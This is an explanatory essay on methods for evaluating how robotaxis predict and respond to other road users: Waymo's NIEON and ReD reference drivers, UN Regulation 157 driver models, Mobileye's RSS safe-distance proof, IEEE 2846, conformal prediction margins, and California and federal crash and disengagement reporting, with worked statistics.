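Waymo's software passed the tests for San Francisco and Phoenix, which covered more than 13,000 scenarios. Kusano and colleagues don't give the collision totals for the software or the human model, so readers can't tell by how much it passed. They do report that in one group of pedestrian scenarios, a new release braked earlier and harder where the old one had passed close by, yet had more simulated collisions. The team judged the new behaviour more conservative and accepted it because the release still met the standard, though others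 might have wanted to know why the collisions increased.

### A driver who never looks away

The human model in these tests is NIEON (non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict). It is never drunk, sleepy or looking at a phone. Waymo notes that no such driver exists, because everyone sometimes looks away from the road. In simulations of reconstructed fatal crashes, NIEON prevented 84% of the serious injury risk in the conflicts it had to respond to.

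The hard part is deciding how fast it should react. Traditional models give drivers a fixed reaction time, such as 1.25 seconds for an unexpected event, but real drivers respond sooner when a situation develops quickly. It's also often unclear when to start the clock, because the car in the driveway has been visible for some time before it becomes a threat. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) describes a way to start the clock when the evidence first becomes surprising. The paper defines surprise as a violation of what the driver expected, for instance about another road user's behaviour.

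Suppose the driver on the main road expects the creeping car to wait. Let $T_1$ be the moment of the first visible sign that it won't, and $T_2$ the moment when no real doubt remains. NIEON's response time, measured from $T_1$, is then

$$t_{\text{response}} = m + k\,(T_2 - T_1)$$

Waymo's researchers fitted this line to 36 rear-end crashes and near-crashes from SHRP2 and got *m* = 0.63 seconds and *k* = 0.47. If the same line applied to cars leaving driveways, NIEON would respond in 0.63 seconds to a car that lurched out, and in 1.57 seconds to one that took two seconds to make its move obvious. Waymo makes the standard stricter by lowering *m*, and it sets a lower value for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for those with vehicles, but Kusano and colleagues don't give either value.

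The standard also depends on a judgement about intention, because somebody has to decide what a reasonable driver would have expected the other car to do, and when its behaviour stopped matching that expectation. In the rear-end study, two people marked these moments from video and discussed any disagreement of 0.3 seconds or more, which is long enough for a car at 40 miles an hour to travel more than 5 metres.

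NIEON also has an advantage that no person has. The simulation tries braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps whichever turns out best.

### ReD, the 2026 successor

NIEON needs annotators and doesn't revise its manoeuvre once it has begun. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, 2026) presents a model that removes both limits. Waymo calls it ReD, for Reference Driver, and says it uses the model to assess how well its vehicles avoid crashes. Four of the seven authors worked for Waymo. The other three worked at Delft University of Technology, where Waymo paid for part of the research. The paper discloses related patent applications.

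ReD simulates a driver's reasoning every 0.2 seconds. It starts from what a person could see, mainly the other car's apparent size and how fast that size is growing, and ignores growth too slow for the eye to detect. From these cues it keeps 75 estimates of the other car's position and motion, and projects each up to six seconds ahead with random variation.

The projections favour paths that respect the norms of the road, such as staying in lane or giving way. ReD assumes that other drivers intend to follow these norms and makes no separate estimate of their intentions. When a driver visibly breaks a norm, the assumption no longer applies, and the simulated driver starts to account for everything the other car could physically do.

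Meanwhile the simulated driver follows a plan and keeps a running total of surprise:

$$E_t = E_{t-1} + \lambda\,\epsilon_t$$

The term $\epsilon_t$ is the gap between the best outcome the driver could hope for and the one the current plan now offers. The constant λ sets how quickly surprise builds up. When the accumulated surprise $E_t$ reaches 1, the driver drops the plan and looks for a new one. A likely collision makes $\epsilon_t$ large, so $E_t$ rises fast and the driver responds sooner.

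To find a new plan, ReD tries 100 combinations of braking, accelerating and steering, keeps the best tenth, generates 100 more around those, and repeats this for ten rounds. Apart from leaving the road, it penalizes collisions most heavily. It also penalizes crossing lane lines, harsh control and lost speed. If the new plan works out worse than expected, surprise builds again and ReD replans. Active inference, the theory behind the model, also rewards plans for gathering information, but removing that reward made almost no difference in these tests.

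In one simulated run, the car ahead braked sharply. ReD took 0.6 seconds to perceive it and another 0.6 seconds to accumulate enough surprise. Moving the foot to the brake took 0.2 seconds more, for a total of 1.4 seconds.

Schumann and colleagues compared ReD with people in three kinds of conflict:

| Conflict | Human data | How ReD compared |
|---|---|---|
| The car ahead brakes suddenly | Pooled results from earlier experiments, plus braking recorded in real traffic | Response times grew with the gap between the cars, and braking with urgency, much as in people |
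| An oncoming car crosses into the driver's lane at a steep, medium or shallow angle | 21 or 22 drivers per angle in a simulator at the University of Leeds | Usually escaped to the same side as people and, like them, mostly crashed at the medium angle, but steered at least half a second late at the shallow one |
| A car turns right into the driver's lane without giving way | 26 first responses in each of two versions, in a Canadian simulator | Median response times mostly within 0.2 seconds of people's, with slightly fewer crashes in the harder version |

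The last row is the best evidence because the researchers set 13 of the model's parameters by hand to match the first two conflicts, then kept them unchanged for the third. ReD's response times varied less than people's, which is unsurprising for a single simulated driver.

The oncoming-car results also show why a fixed reaction time makes a poor standard. Johnson, Engström and colleagues ran the Leeds experiment to study how people choose and carry out an evasive manoeuvre (*Looking for an out*, 2025). Drivers took roughly 3.5 to 4.5 seconds to respond, because at first they couldn't tell whether the other car would keep coming or turn back. *Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts* (2026) calls this a "stimulus–wait–response" pattern. A driver who swerves at once may move into the path of a car returning to its own lane.

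ReD crashed in 82% of the medium-angle runs. This fell to 52% when it could consider ten times as many plans, so some of the crashes come from deliberate limits on the simulated driver's planning. These limits make ReD more realistic, but they also make it an odd standard. Waymo describes ReD as a "careful and competent" driver, but it was fitted to whoever drove in the simulators. In a test that compares collisions, a robotaxi could hit the oncoming car in most of the medium-angle runs and still match the standard.

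A decent reply to this is that no driver should have to know the future. When the researchers removed the random variation from ReD's projections, it avoided every crash with the oncoming car, but only because that car happened to keep going. Removing its assumption that others follow the rules also prevented nearly all the crashes at the intersection, but made the simulated driver unrealistically timid in ordinary traffic. Still, an automated vehicle can react faster and consider more plans than a person, so regulators might reasonably expect it to outperform the simulated driver, not just match it.

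The published evidence also covers only some of the conflicts that an autonomous vehicle must handle. Every test involved one other vehicle, which never reacted to the simulated driver. None involved a pedestrian, and according to the paper, ReD would need further visual cues to detect one stepping into the road. Pedestrians and cyclists accounted for 48% of the scenarios in Waymo's 2022 library.

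### The driver models in UN Regulation 157

In Europe, UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2021, sets the standard for systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, from the European Commission's research centre, explains that the regulation uses two driver models to separate preventable conflicts, in which the automated car should avoid a crash, from unpreventable ones.

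One of these conflicts is a cut-in, where a slower car moves into the lane just ahead. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) describes how the first model, the "competent and careful" driver, responds. The model, which can't steer, does not react until the other car strays more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its own lane. It then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and 0.75 seconds to begin braking, and it brakes only if a collision is less than 2 seconds away. Its deceleration reaches 7.6 metres per second squared after another 0.6 seconds.

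These values determine which crashes count as unpreventable under the model. Suppose the slower car holds a steady speed 10 metres per second below that of the car behind. The gap shrinks by 11.5 metres before the model brakes and by about 9.5 metres during braking. If the cut-in starts less than 21 metres ahead, and the slower car is in the lane by the time the gap closes, the cars collide.

Olleja and colleagues tested the model on 38 real cut-ins from SHRP2, all near-crashes in which the driver had braked in time. They replaced the driver's braking with the model's. The model braked later than the driver in 27 of the 34 cases where it braked, typically by half a second, and it crashed in three. In those three, the other car moved across quickly, and the model's delays stay the same however fast a car cuts in.

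The regulation's second model projects both cars' paths and brakes in proportion to the risk. It had no crashes, but it usually braked earlier than people did, in five cases by more than 2 seconds, and once for a vehicle two lanes away. A standard this cautious could classify crashes as preventable even when no human could have avoided them. The first model's late braking is more worrying, because a car that matches that model could be worse than the people it replaces. The sample was small, and two-thirds of its drivers were under 35, so unusually careful driving probably doesn't explain why the first model braked later than they did.

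### Who chooses the scenarios and the standard

Waymo has an obvious conflict of interest because it selects and groups the scenarios, sets the response time of NIEON, the benchmark for passing, and reports the result. It could make the test easier through its choice of scenarios, grouping or response time without lying about the outcome.

Waymo's main reply is that it publishes its models, which lets outsiders look for faults. This can work, as Olleja and colleagues found faults in both of Regulation 157's driver models by using openly available versions. But the work on Regulation 157 also shows that letting a regulator set the standard doesn't guarantee a better one. The regulation gives no reasons for the first model's values, and the background to them comes from a Japanese car manufacturers' association.

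Waymo has also released research code for ReD and says it is working with regulators and the engineering body SAE towards agreement on how to use such models. The code helps academics more than competitors or regulators because its licence is non-commercial. The licence allows benchmarking for research publications, but a rival company probably couldn't use the code to approve its own software. Agreement through SAE would help more, since Waymo would then share control of the pass mark.

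Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, object that scenario tests concentrate on avoiding collisions and lack a way to judge driving as a whole. A robotaxi that brakes for no reason or blocks a junction could pass every conflict in the library. It is also unsettled who should choose the scenarios. Outsiders can't tell from the published driver model which 13,000 scenes were in the test. An independent body could write its own scenes and keep them secret until the day of the test, so that no developer could tune its software to them. But it would need the developer's help to run them, because each scene has to include data in the form that the vehicle's own cameras, radar and lidar would produce.

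## The case for bounding what others might do instead of guessing what they intend

No scenario library can include everything drivers might do. Some engineers therefore want a guarantee that covers every move another driver could reasonably make, tested or not. They assume limits on other people's behaviour, such as how hard the car in front can brake, and prove that the vehicle avoids a crash as long as everyone stays within those limits. The vehicle doesn't need to predict whether the driver ahead is about to brake, because it keeps enough distance either way.

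Anyone with a vehicle's log can check whether the vehicle kept a required distance throughout a drive, but a developer can't prove that its software correctly infers what other drivers intend.

The main industrial advocate of bounding what others might do is Mobileye, an Israeli company that supplies driver-assistance technology to carmakers. Mobileye argues that perception has right answers, since any two people will agree on whether there is a car ahead, but that they may reasonably disagree about whether to yield to a car at an intersection. It considers predicting human behaviour "unwieldy" and doesn't want the safety of its driving decisions to depend on such predictions.

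### A following distance with a proof

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) sets out Mobileye's alternative, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into five rules. A car must not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It must take care where its view is limited, and avoid any crash it can avoid without causing another.

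The first rule requires a following distance that is safe even in the worst case, when the front car brakes at its assumed maximum while the rear car keeps speeding up for a moment before it responds. Let $v_r$ and $v_f$ be the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ the rear car's response time, $a$ its greatest acceleration during that time, $b_{\min}$ the least braking it will then apply, and $b_{\max}$ the front car's hardest braking.

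During its response time the rear car travels $v_r\rho + a\rho^2/2$ and reaches a speed of $v_r + \rho a$. It then needs $(v_r+\rho a)^2/(2b_{\min})$ to stop. The front car stops in $v_f^2/(2b_{\max})$. Once the two speeds are equal, the front car will be the slower one from then on, because it brakes harder, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end, and the cars don't collide if the initial gap is more than

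$$d_{\min} = \left[v_r\rho + \frac{a\rho^2}{2} + \frac{(v_r+\rho a)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right]_+$$

The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero, as when the front car is pulling away quickly.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (about 45 miles an hour), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, *a* = 2 metres per second squared and $b_{\min}$ = 4. If the front car can brake at up to 8, the distance is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres. Other limits on its braking give different distances:

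| Hardest braking assumed for the front car | Required gap | Gap in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 32.0 m | 1.6 |
| 8 m/s² | 40.4 m | 2.0 |
| 10 m/s² | 45.4 m | 2.3 |
| No limit (it stops dead) | 65.4 m | 3.3 |

The guarantee holds only if the front car brakes no harder than the developer assumed. If a robotaxi keeps 32 metres back because its developer assumed a maximum of 6 metres per second squared, and the front car brakes at 8, the robotaxi could hit it at about 8 metres per second, or 18 miles an hour. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept this. They write that the rear car can't determine how good the front car's brakes are, and that assuming a very high maximum makes for extremely defensive driving.

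The rest of the proof works by induction. When the gap falls to $d_{\min}$, the rear car has ρ seconds to respond and must then brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. By the definition of $d_{\min}$, it can't hit the front car in that time, and the same argument applies the next time the gap closes. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems, to confirm the result for cars following one another, and carried the proof over to Python code. The proof is much better evidence on this question than a test score, since it covers every speed and every pattern of braking within the limits.

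### When the other driver breaks the rules

At a driveway, RSS relies on right of way. The robotaxi on the main road has priority, so it may drive normally as long as the driver in the driveway could still stop short of the lane. If she is creeping at 1 metre per second, takes a second to respond, and has the same acceleration and braking limits as before, she needs 3.1 metres to stop. With a response time of half a second, she needs 1.25 metres. The rule therefore still depends on a guess about how quickly she reacts, though not on what she intends.

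If she crosses that point and keeps coming, she has broken the rules, and the robotaxi must swerve or brake if it can do so without causing another crash. To plan this, RSS uses what Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a "naive prediction", in which the other car keeps its present acceleration until it stops. RSS therefore relies on a crude forecast at the most dangerous moment. If the creeping car in Las Vegas had not yet begun to brake, this method would have predicted that it would continue into the lane, which was roughly the mistake Zoox's software made.

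RSS also guarantees less than it may seem to. Mobileye says in *The Unwritten Rules of the Road, Codified in RSS* (2023) that it believes a vehicle following the rules will never cause an accident. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that no vehicle can be guaranteed never to be in one, because a car hemmed in on a busy highway can't escape a neighbouring car that swerves into it. But the rules also define what counts as causing a crash. If the front car brakes harder than the assumed limit and the robotaxi runs into it, the robotaxi has still followed RSS and doesn't count as having caused the crash.

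Limits on behaviour can also leave out useful information. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a pedestrian at a crossing who has a red light. The approaching car may assume that he will stay on the pavement, so it can drive at normal speed. A careful human driver would probably slow down if the pedestrian was looking at his phone and drifting towards the kerb. Intent prediction tries to use cues like these.

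The obvious reply is that RSS sets a minimum, and a planner can be more careful. Mobileye's own system combines bounding with prediction. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”* reports that the company's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, presented RSS at the CES trade show in 2025 as the answer to planning errors caused by misreading other people's intentions. Mobileye's account of its technology at the show describes a driving policy that learns by practising among simulated cars and pedestrians, with a separate, faster safety layer (Mobileye calls the two parts slow and fast thinking). The system therefore still models what other people do, but mainly to get through traffic.

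Other companies use similar checks. NVIDIA's Safety Force Field, described in its *DriveWorks SDK Reference*, sorts combinations of steering and acceleration into safe and unsafe ones. Popa (2026) reports in *Mobileye to launch its own US robotaxi service in 2027* that Mobileye plans to operate robotaxis in the United States instead of only supplying carmakers, so it may soon have its own record of driverless operation there.

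### Who decides what is reasonable

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the limits. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), a study of the logic of RSS, explains that this is partly a social question because the limits separate assertive driving, which a society accepts, from aggressive driving, which it doesn't. Mobileye gives the example of a residential street lined with parked cars. The safest vehicle would crawl along it in case a child on an electric bike shot out, but no human drives that way, and the street would clog if they did.

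The engineering association IEEE published standard 2846 in 2022 to give developers a common starting point. It lists assumptions about other road users that developers must consider when they build safety models. IEEE (2022) defines "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour as technically possible and "with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". For a car following another vehicle, the standard requires an assumption about how hard the vehicle in front may brake. For a pedestrian crossing the road, it covers walking speed, changes of direction and response time. It also covers intersections and people hidden behind a bus or a tree.

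The standard identifies the quantities but doesn't set their values, which can make a large difference. IEEE's accompanying review of research found measured pedestrian speeds from about 1.5 metres per second for an average walker to 12.4 for a running jaywalker, which is about as fast as any human has ever run. In two seconds, the walker covers 3 metres and the runner almost 25. A car that allowed for the runner's speed at every kerb would hardly move, but if it allowed only for the walker's, it would have no guarantee against hitting a jogger.

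Regulators had set few of these numbers by then. Germany allowed developers to assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 metres per second squared, which gives the 45.4-metre gap in the table. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) instead derived limits for four scenarios from recordings of real traffic. This seems a sensible way to choose them, although it makes an argument that was meant to avoid prediction depend on statistics again. If one driver in 10,000 brakes harder than the limit, the proof doesn't cover that driver. Still, it's much easier to measure how hard people brake than to find out what they intend.

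In April 2025, IEEE published guidance on choosing and validating the values, and in May 2026 it published an amendment covering more scenarios and road users. IEEE (2026) lists Waymo, Zoox, Aurora and NVIDIA among the working group's eight active voting members, but membership doesn't show that a company's vehicles obey any particular limit. The working group states that the standard doesn't cover errors in perception and prediction or guarantee the safety of the whole system.

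### Every position another car could reach

RSS uses a formula for each kind of encounter. A more general method computes a reachable set, which contains every state a road user could reach within a given time. The planner chooses a path that avoids all these sets. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) explains that the exact set is often impossible to compute, so engineers use a larger one that is certain to contain it. The extra states can become a problem over long periods.

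Even the exact set of positions a car could reach grows quickly. A car travelling at 15 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared and accelerate at 3 will be between 11 and 16.5 metres ahead after one second. After three seconds it could have stopped after 14 metres or be 58.5 metres away, a range of 44 metres. An oncoming car accelerating sideways at 2 metres per second squared could cross a 3.5-metre lane in under two seconds, so a planner that relied only on physical limits could barely use an ordinary two-lane road.

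Engineers shrink the sets by assuming that people obey traffic law. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) describes a test of its method on a road with a no-passing sign. Deleting the illegal areas left a set that was still "quite conservative", because deletion ignores how the car moves from one moment to the next. Computing only the legal behaviours gave a tighter set.

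Every assumption about other road users that lets the vehicle drive less cautiously also narrows the safety guarantee. *SanDRA* (2025), which checks driving decisions proposed by a large language model, guarantees no collisions only if other road users follow the traffic rules it assumes. Drivers sometimes break those rules. One left a turn-only lane before a crash with a left-turning robotaxi from Cruise, which was then General Motors' driverless taxi company. A planner can include such illegal paths among those it considers possible, but the vehicle then has to wait for almost everyone.

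### Widening the forecast when someone behaves oddly

A vehicle can use forecasts and limits together. It might trust a narrow forecast while a person behaves as expected, then allow for a much wider range of movements once they stop doing so. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, developed this idea in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018).

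Their method begins with a model of what a person is trying to do. The model gives each possible action *u* in situation *x* a value *Q*, which is higher for actions that serve the person's assumed goal. The probability of an action is

$$P(u\mid x,\beta) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(x,u)}}{\sum_{u'} e^{\beta Q(x,u')}}$$

The number β measures how well the model describes this person at the moment. When β is high, the person almost always takes the highest-value action, and when it is zero, every action is equally likely. The robot updates its belief about β with Bayes' rule each time the person moves.

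Suppose a pedestrian can either keep walking along the pavement or turn into the road, and the model assigns the first action a value one unit higher. The robot starts with equal probabilities for β = 4 and β = 0, which gives a 74% chance that she keeps walking along the pavement. If she takes one step towards the road, the probability that β = 4 drops from 50% to about 3%, and the predicted chance that she will return to the pavement falls to 52%. The robot then gives her more room because her step is evidence that its model predicts her poorly, even though it hasn't inferred what she wants.

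Fisac and colleagues combined these forecasts with a worst-case limit on how far their quadcopter could stray from its planned path. This produced a probability of safety, and they demonstrated the quadcopter flying around a person. David Fridovich-Keil, one of the team, later led a journal paper on the approach. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) applied a similar idea to a human-driven car, expanding the car's reachable set when confidence in the forecast fell. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) is about making the calculations faster.

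The method widens a forecast only after the person has done something unexpected. A driver who waits normally and then suddenly pulls out of a driveway may give less than a second of warning, so the vehicle needs some margin before that happens.

### Sizing a margin from past errors

Conformal prediction provides one. It takes any forecaster, good or bad, and uses its past errors to work out how wide a margin it needs. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, describe the standard procedure. A developer collects *N* recordings that played no part in training the forecaster. For each one it finds the largest gap between the forecast and actual positions at any time:

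$$e = \max_t \lVert \hat{s}_t - s_t\rVert$$

It sorts these errors from smallest to largest and takes as its margin *r* the one in position

$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

where α is the acceptable chance of failure. With 99 recordings and α = 0.1, *k* is 90. If the 90th-smallest error is 1.8 metres, the planner treats every point within 1.8 metres of the forecast as possibly occupied. The guarantee is that

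$$\Pr(e_{\text{new}} \le r) \ge 1-\alpha$$

so a new road user will stay within the margin for the whole forecast at least 90% of the time. The reasoning is simple. If the new case is the same kind of case as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, and 90 of those places are within the margin. Nobody has to assume anything about psychology or the shape of the errors.

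The 90% is an average over all cases, so the margin can hold less often for some road users. If about an eighth of them make sharp turns, as in the Argoverse 2 validation set, the margin could hold for only 68% of those turning and 93% of the others, and still average about 90%. Very small failure rates also require a lot of data. For an α of one in a million, the formula gives no finite margin with fewer than 999,999 recordings.

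The guarantee also requires the new case and the recorded ones to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. A new city, fog or heavier traffic can break this condition. *When Environments Shift* (2026) tries to preserve the guarantee when traffic density, visibility or social norms differ from those in the recordings.

A vehicle's own behavior can break the condition. Suppose a developer records how pedestrians behave in front of a cautious robotaxi, finds that they rarely stray far from the forecast, and reduces the margin. The robotaxi now drives faster and passes closer, so pedestrians react differently and the errors recorded earlier may no longer apply. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny, 2025) calls this an "endogenous distribution shift" and reports that repeatedly recalibrating the margin improved success rates by up to 9.6% over other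 conformal methods in simulations with two or three road users.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues show how badly a fixed margin can fail. In their simulation, a pedestrian moved away as a car approached, but the car's forecaster ignored this reaction. The pedestrian was supposed to stay within the margin in 90% of runs, but with fixed margins of about 0.54 metres, the share fell to almost zero. Recalculating the margin after each round also failed at first, because each new margin was based on pedestrians' reactions to the previous plan.

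Their solution adds an allowance for the change of plan:

$$r_{\text{next}} = q + L\,\lVert \pi_{\text{next}} - \pi\rVert$$

Here *q* is the margin calculated from the latest recordings, the last term measures how much the car's planned actions will change, and *L* is the limit on how far a given change can shift the pedestrian's path. The margin started deliberately large and settled at about 0.78 metres, and the car met the 90% target throughout.

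The result depends on *L*, another limit on how strongly people may react. The researchers wrote the simulated pedestrian's behaviour themselves, but on a real street a developer would have to estimate *L*, and one person who panics could exceed it. A failed margin doesn't always lead to a crash. In a second simulation, quadcopters that had learned to avoid each other had no collisions under any of the methods, including those without a valid guarantee.

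Mobileye and NVIDIA have publicly described rule-based safety checks, but no robotaxi operator appears to have said that it sets its margins by conformal prediction. A developer that used this method could also check the result easily, by counting how often people left the margin after each software release and comparing that with the promised rate.

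## The case for counting what happens on public roads

Simulated pedestrians move as programmed, and recorded pedestrians can't react to the robotaxi being tested. On public roads, a robotaxi meets people who are late for work, irritated by it, or curious whether it will stop. Engineers who trust road data most would therefore count what happens when robotaxis drive among such people. They would give more weight to how often a robotaxi crashes than to its benchmark scores, whether those scores are good or poor.

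Counting injuries on public roads is attractive because the public mainly wants to avoid them, and counting them requires no theory of intention. It is harder to ensure that the counts measure what they appear to.

### California's count of takeovers

Crashes are rare in testing, so California long relied on counting disengagements, which occur when the human driver or the system switches off a test vehicle's automated driving. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) gives the old definition, which covered technical failures and situations where the driver had to take over immediately for safety. Companies with testing permits had to report their disengagements every year, describe the cause of each, and state the miles they tested.

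The Robot Report lists the causes Waymo gave for its 63 disengagements in 2017, when it had one every 5,596 miles. Waymo attributed five of them to "incorrect behavior prediction of other traffic participants".

Khan, LeMaster and Najm (2024), in *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, sorted the 2022 and 2023 reports by cause for the US Department of Transportation. Prediction was the largest category, at about 24% of reports with a known cause, ahead of planning at 21% and perception at 17%.

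But most of the prediction reports came from Apple, which was then testing its own system. Apple filed 73% of all reports in 2022 and 49% in 2023. Prediction accounted for 25% of Apple's reports in 2022 and 60% in 2023, which works out at about 3,400 of the roughly 3,500 prediction reports from all companies. Perception and control accounted for 99% of Waymo's 2022 reports, so almost none were about prediction. The 24% therefore reflects Apple's test programme more than the industry.

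The descriptions also give little detail. California supplied no list of causes, so safety drivers answered whatever prompts their employer gave them. Khan and colleagues found only 542 different descriptions among nearly 14,800 reports. A takeover itself destroys some of the evidence. If a safety driver brakes because she thinks the software has misjudged a car in a driveway, nobody sees what the robotaxi would have done, and that car's driver may respond to her braking.

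Comparing companies is even less reliable, because they had different thresholds for taking over and for reporting it. *California Disengagement Reports reveal tidbits*, a post on the blog 4brad, points out that a driver may take over to prevent a crash, because of an unfounded fear, because the software has detected a fault, or just to stop holding up traffic. A company that tells its drivers to take over at the slightest doubt will have more disengagements and probably safer tests. According to Khan and colleagues, Waymo simulated what would have happened without each takeover and left it out of the count if nothing bad happened in the simulation. Those simulations need assumptions about how other road users would have behaved, so Waymo's count partly depended on the kind of model that road data is supposed to check.

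The companies also drove on different roads, and a mile of freeway has far fewer pedestrians than a mile of central San Francisco. Finally, the reports excluded commercial driverless service. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and September 2025, but it didn't have to report disengagements for miles driven under its deployment permit. The state's last annual figures, in California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), cover about 9 million test miles from all companies. The DMV says the reports are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

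### What California collects now

The DMV dropped disengagement reports in its April 2026 rules. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that they "did not provide meaningful safety insights", partly because they included precautionary and routine takeovers. Under the California DMV regulation, companies instead send monthly reports on:

- **System failures**, meaning malfunctions that prevent the ADS from reliably doing its part of the driving. A company must report a failure even if a simulation predicts that no crash would have followed.
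- **Immobilizations**, in which a driverless vehicle stops in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it.
- **Hard braking** on roads with limits of 35 miles an hour or more. The threshold is a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared, about half the force of gravity, for at least half a second, with a loss of at least 3 metres per second in speed.
- **Miles driven** in autonomous mode.

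These duties began 120 days after the rules took effect. They apply to both testing and commercial service, except that companies report hard braking only for test vehicles. Since July 2026, police officers have also been able to issue a notice when a robotaxi appears to break a traffic law, and the company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours.

The new rules are an improvement because they stop companies from using simulation to excuse a failure, but they provide little information about prediction. A wrong forecast from software that is otherwise working normally may not count as a malfunction, so a company may not have to report it when a driver takes over because of one. A company could name prediction as the "type of software issue" behind a failure, but the regulation doesn't require that detail.

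The braking reports come closer to measuring prediction errors. They include the type of object that made the vehicle brake, its distance and how quickly the gap was closing, but not the forecast or whether the braking was necessary. If a robotaxi brakes hard for a car creeping out of a driveway, the entry is the same whether the driver was about to pull out or was only trying to see past a parked van. California's previous public measure of prediction errors was poor, but the reports that replaced it provide almost no measure of them.

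### How many miles are enough

Crashes are less ambiguous than takeovers, but the worst ones are so rare that a safe record can reflect luck. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research institute RAND calculated in 2016 how far a fleet would have to drive to rule out luck. Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles in 2013, and 32,719 people died on the roads, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

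Suppose a fleet drives *n* miles without a death. If its true rate is λ per mile, and deaths occur independently, the chance of such a clean record is $e^{-\lambda n}$. To claim with 95% confidence that the fleet is no worse than human drivers, the company needs this chance to be at most 5% when λ equals the human rate:

$$e^{-\lambda n} \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{-\ln 0.05}{\lambda} = \frac{3.00}{1.09\times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

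One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to 578 million. By June 2026, companies across the industry had reported a total of two deaths to the federal government.

Estimating a fleet's fatality rate takes far more driving than showing that the rate is no worse than average. An estimate accurate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, which a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would record in about 8.8 billion miles. At 4 million miles a week, roughly Waymo's pace in mid-2026, that would take more than 40 years.

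Measuring less severe outcomes takes far fewer miles. Americans reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles in 2013, so a fleet would need to drive about 4 million miles without an injury to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. This is why most comparisons with human drivers use injuries, airbag deployments or police-reported crashes.

California requires 50,000 test miles per phase. By the same formula, completing them without an injury would rule out only injury rates above 60 per million miles, nearly 80 times the human average. The requirement may expose obvious faults, but it can't show that a vehicle is safe enough to carry passengers.

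Developers also keep changing the software. A fleet driving 4 million miles a week would take 16 months to cover 275 million miles, and the calculation assumes that the risk stays constant throughout. A company that releases an update every few weeks must either combine the records of different versions or start counting again with each release.

### Counting one manoeuvre

Counting incidents by manoeuvre measures prediction more directly. In an unprotected left turn, a car crosses oncoming traffic without a green arrow, so the software must predict what the oncoming drivers will do. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022) describes a June 2022 crash in which the robotaxi wrongly predicted that an oncoming car would turn right. Cruise wrote that this was the only such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns.

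One crash in 123,560 turns doesn't mean that the true risk was 1 in 123,560. If every turn carries the same small risk *p*, the chance of one crash or none in *n* turns is $(1+np)e^{-np}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest risk that is still reasonably consistent with the record:

$$(1+np)\,e^{-np} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad np = 4.74 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{1}{26{,}000}$$

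A similar calculation gives a lower bound of about 1 in 2.4 million. The record is therefore consistent with risks that differ by a factor of more than 90. A fleet making 10,000 such turns a day would average one crash every two or three days at the upper bound, or one every eight months at the lower bound.

Cruise didn't give a comparable figure for human drivers, so the filing doesn't show whether its cars were better or worse than people at left turns. It also didn't report how often the software misjudged an oncoming car without causing a collision. Many oncoming drivers will slow down for a car that turns in front of them, which hides the mistake.

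### Federal crash reports

The main public source of crash data is the Standing General Order, which NHTSA first issued in 2021 to find possible defects. Companies must report qualifying crashes in which an ADS was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. The early versions covered almost any physical contact, but the third amendment, in force since 16 June 2025, raised the threshold for property damage closer to the level at which human drivers have to call the police. Totals from before and after that date are therefore not directly comparable.

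California's 2026 rules require companies to keep sending reports to the state in the June 2025 format even if NHTSA rescinds the order.

The order doesn't require companies to report miles driven, so its data show the number of crashes but not the crash rate. Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless miles. Other operators publish little or nothing, so researchers can't calculate their crash rates.

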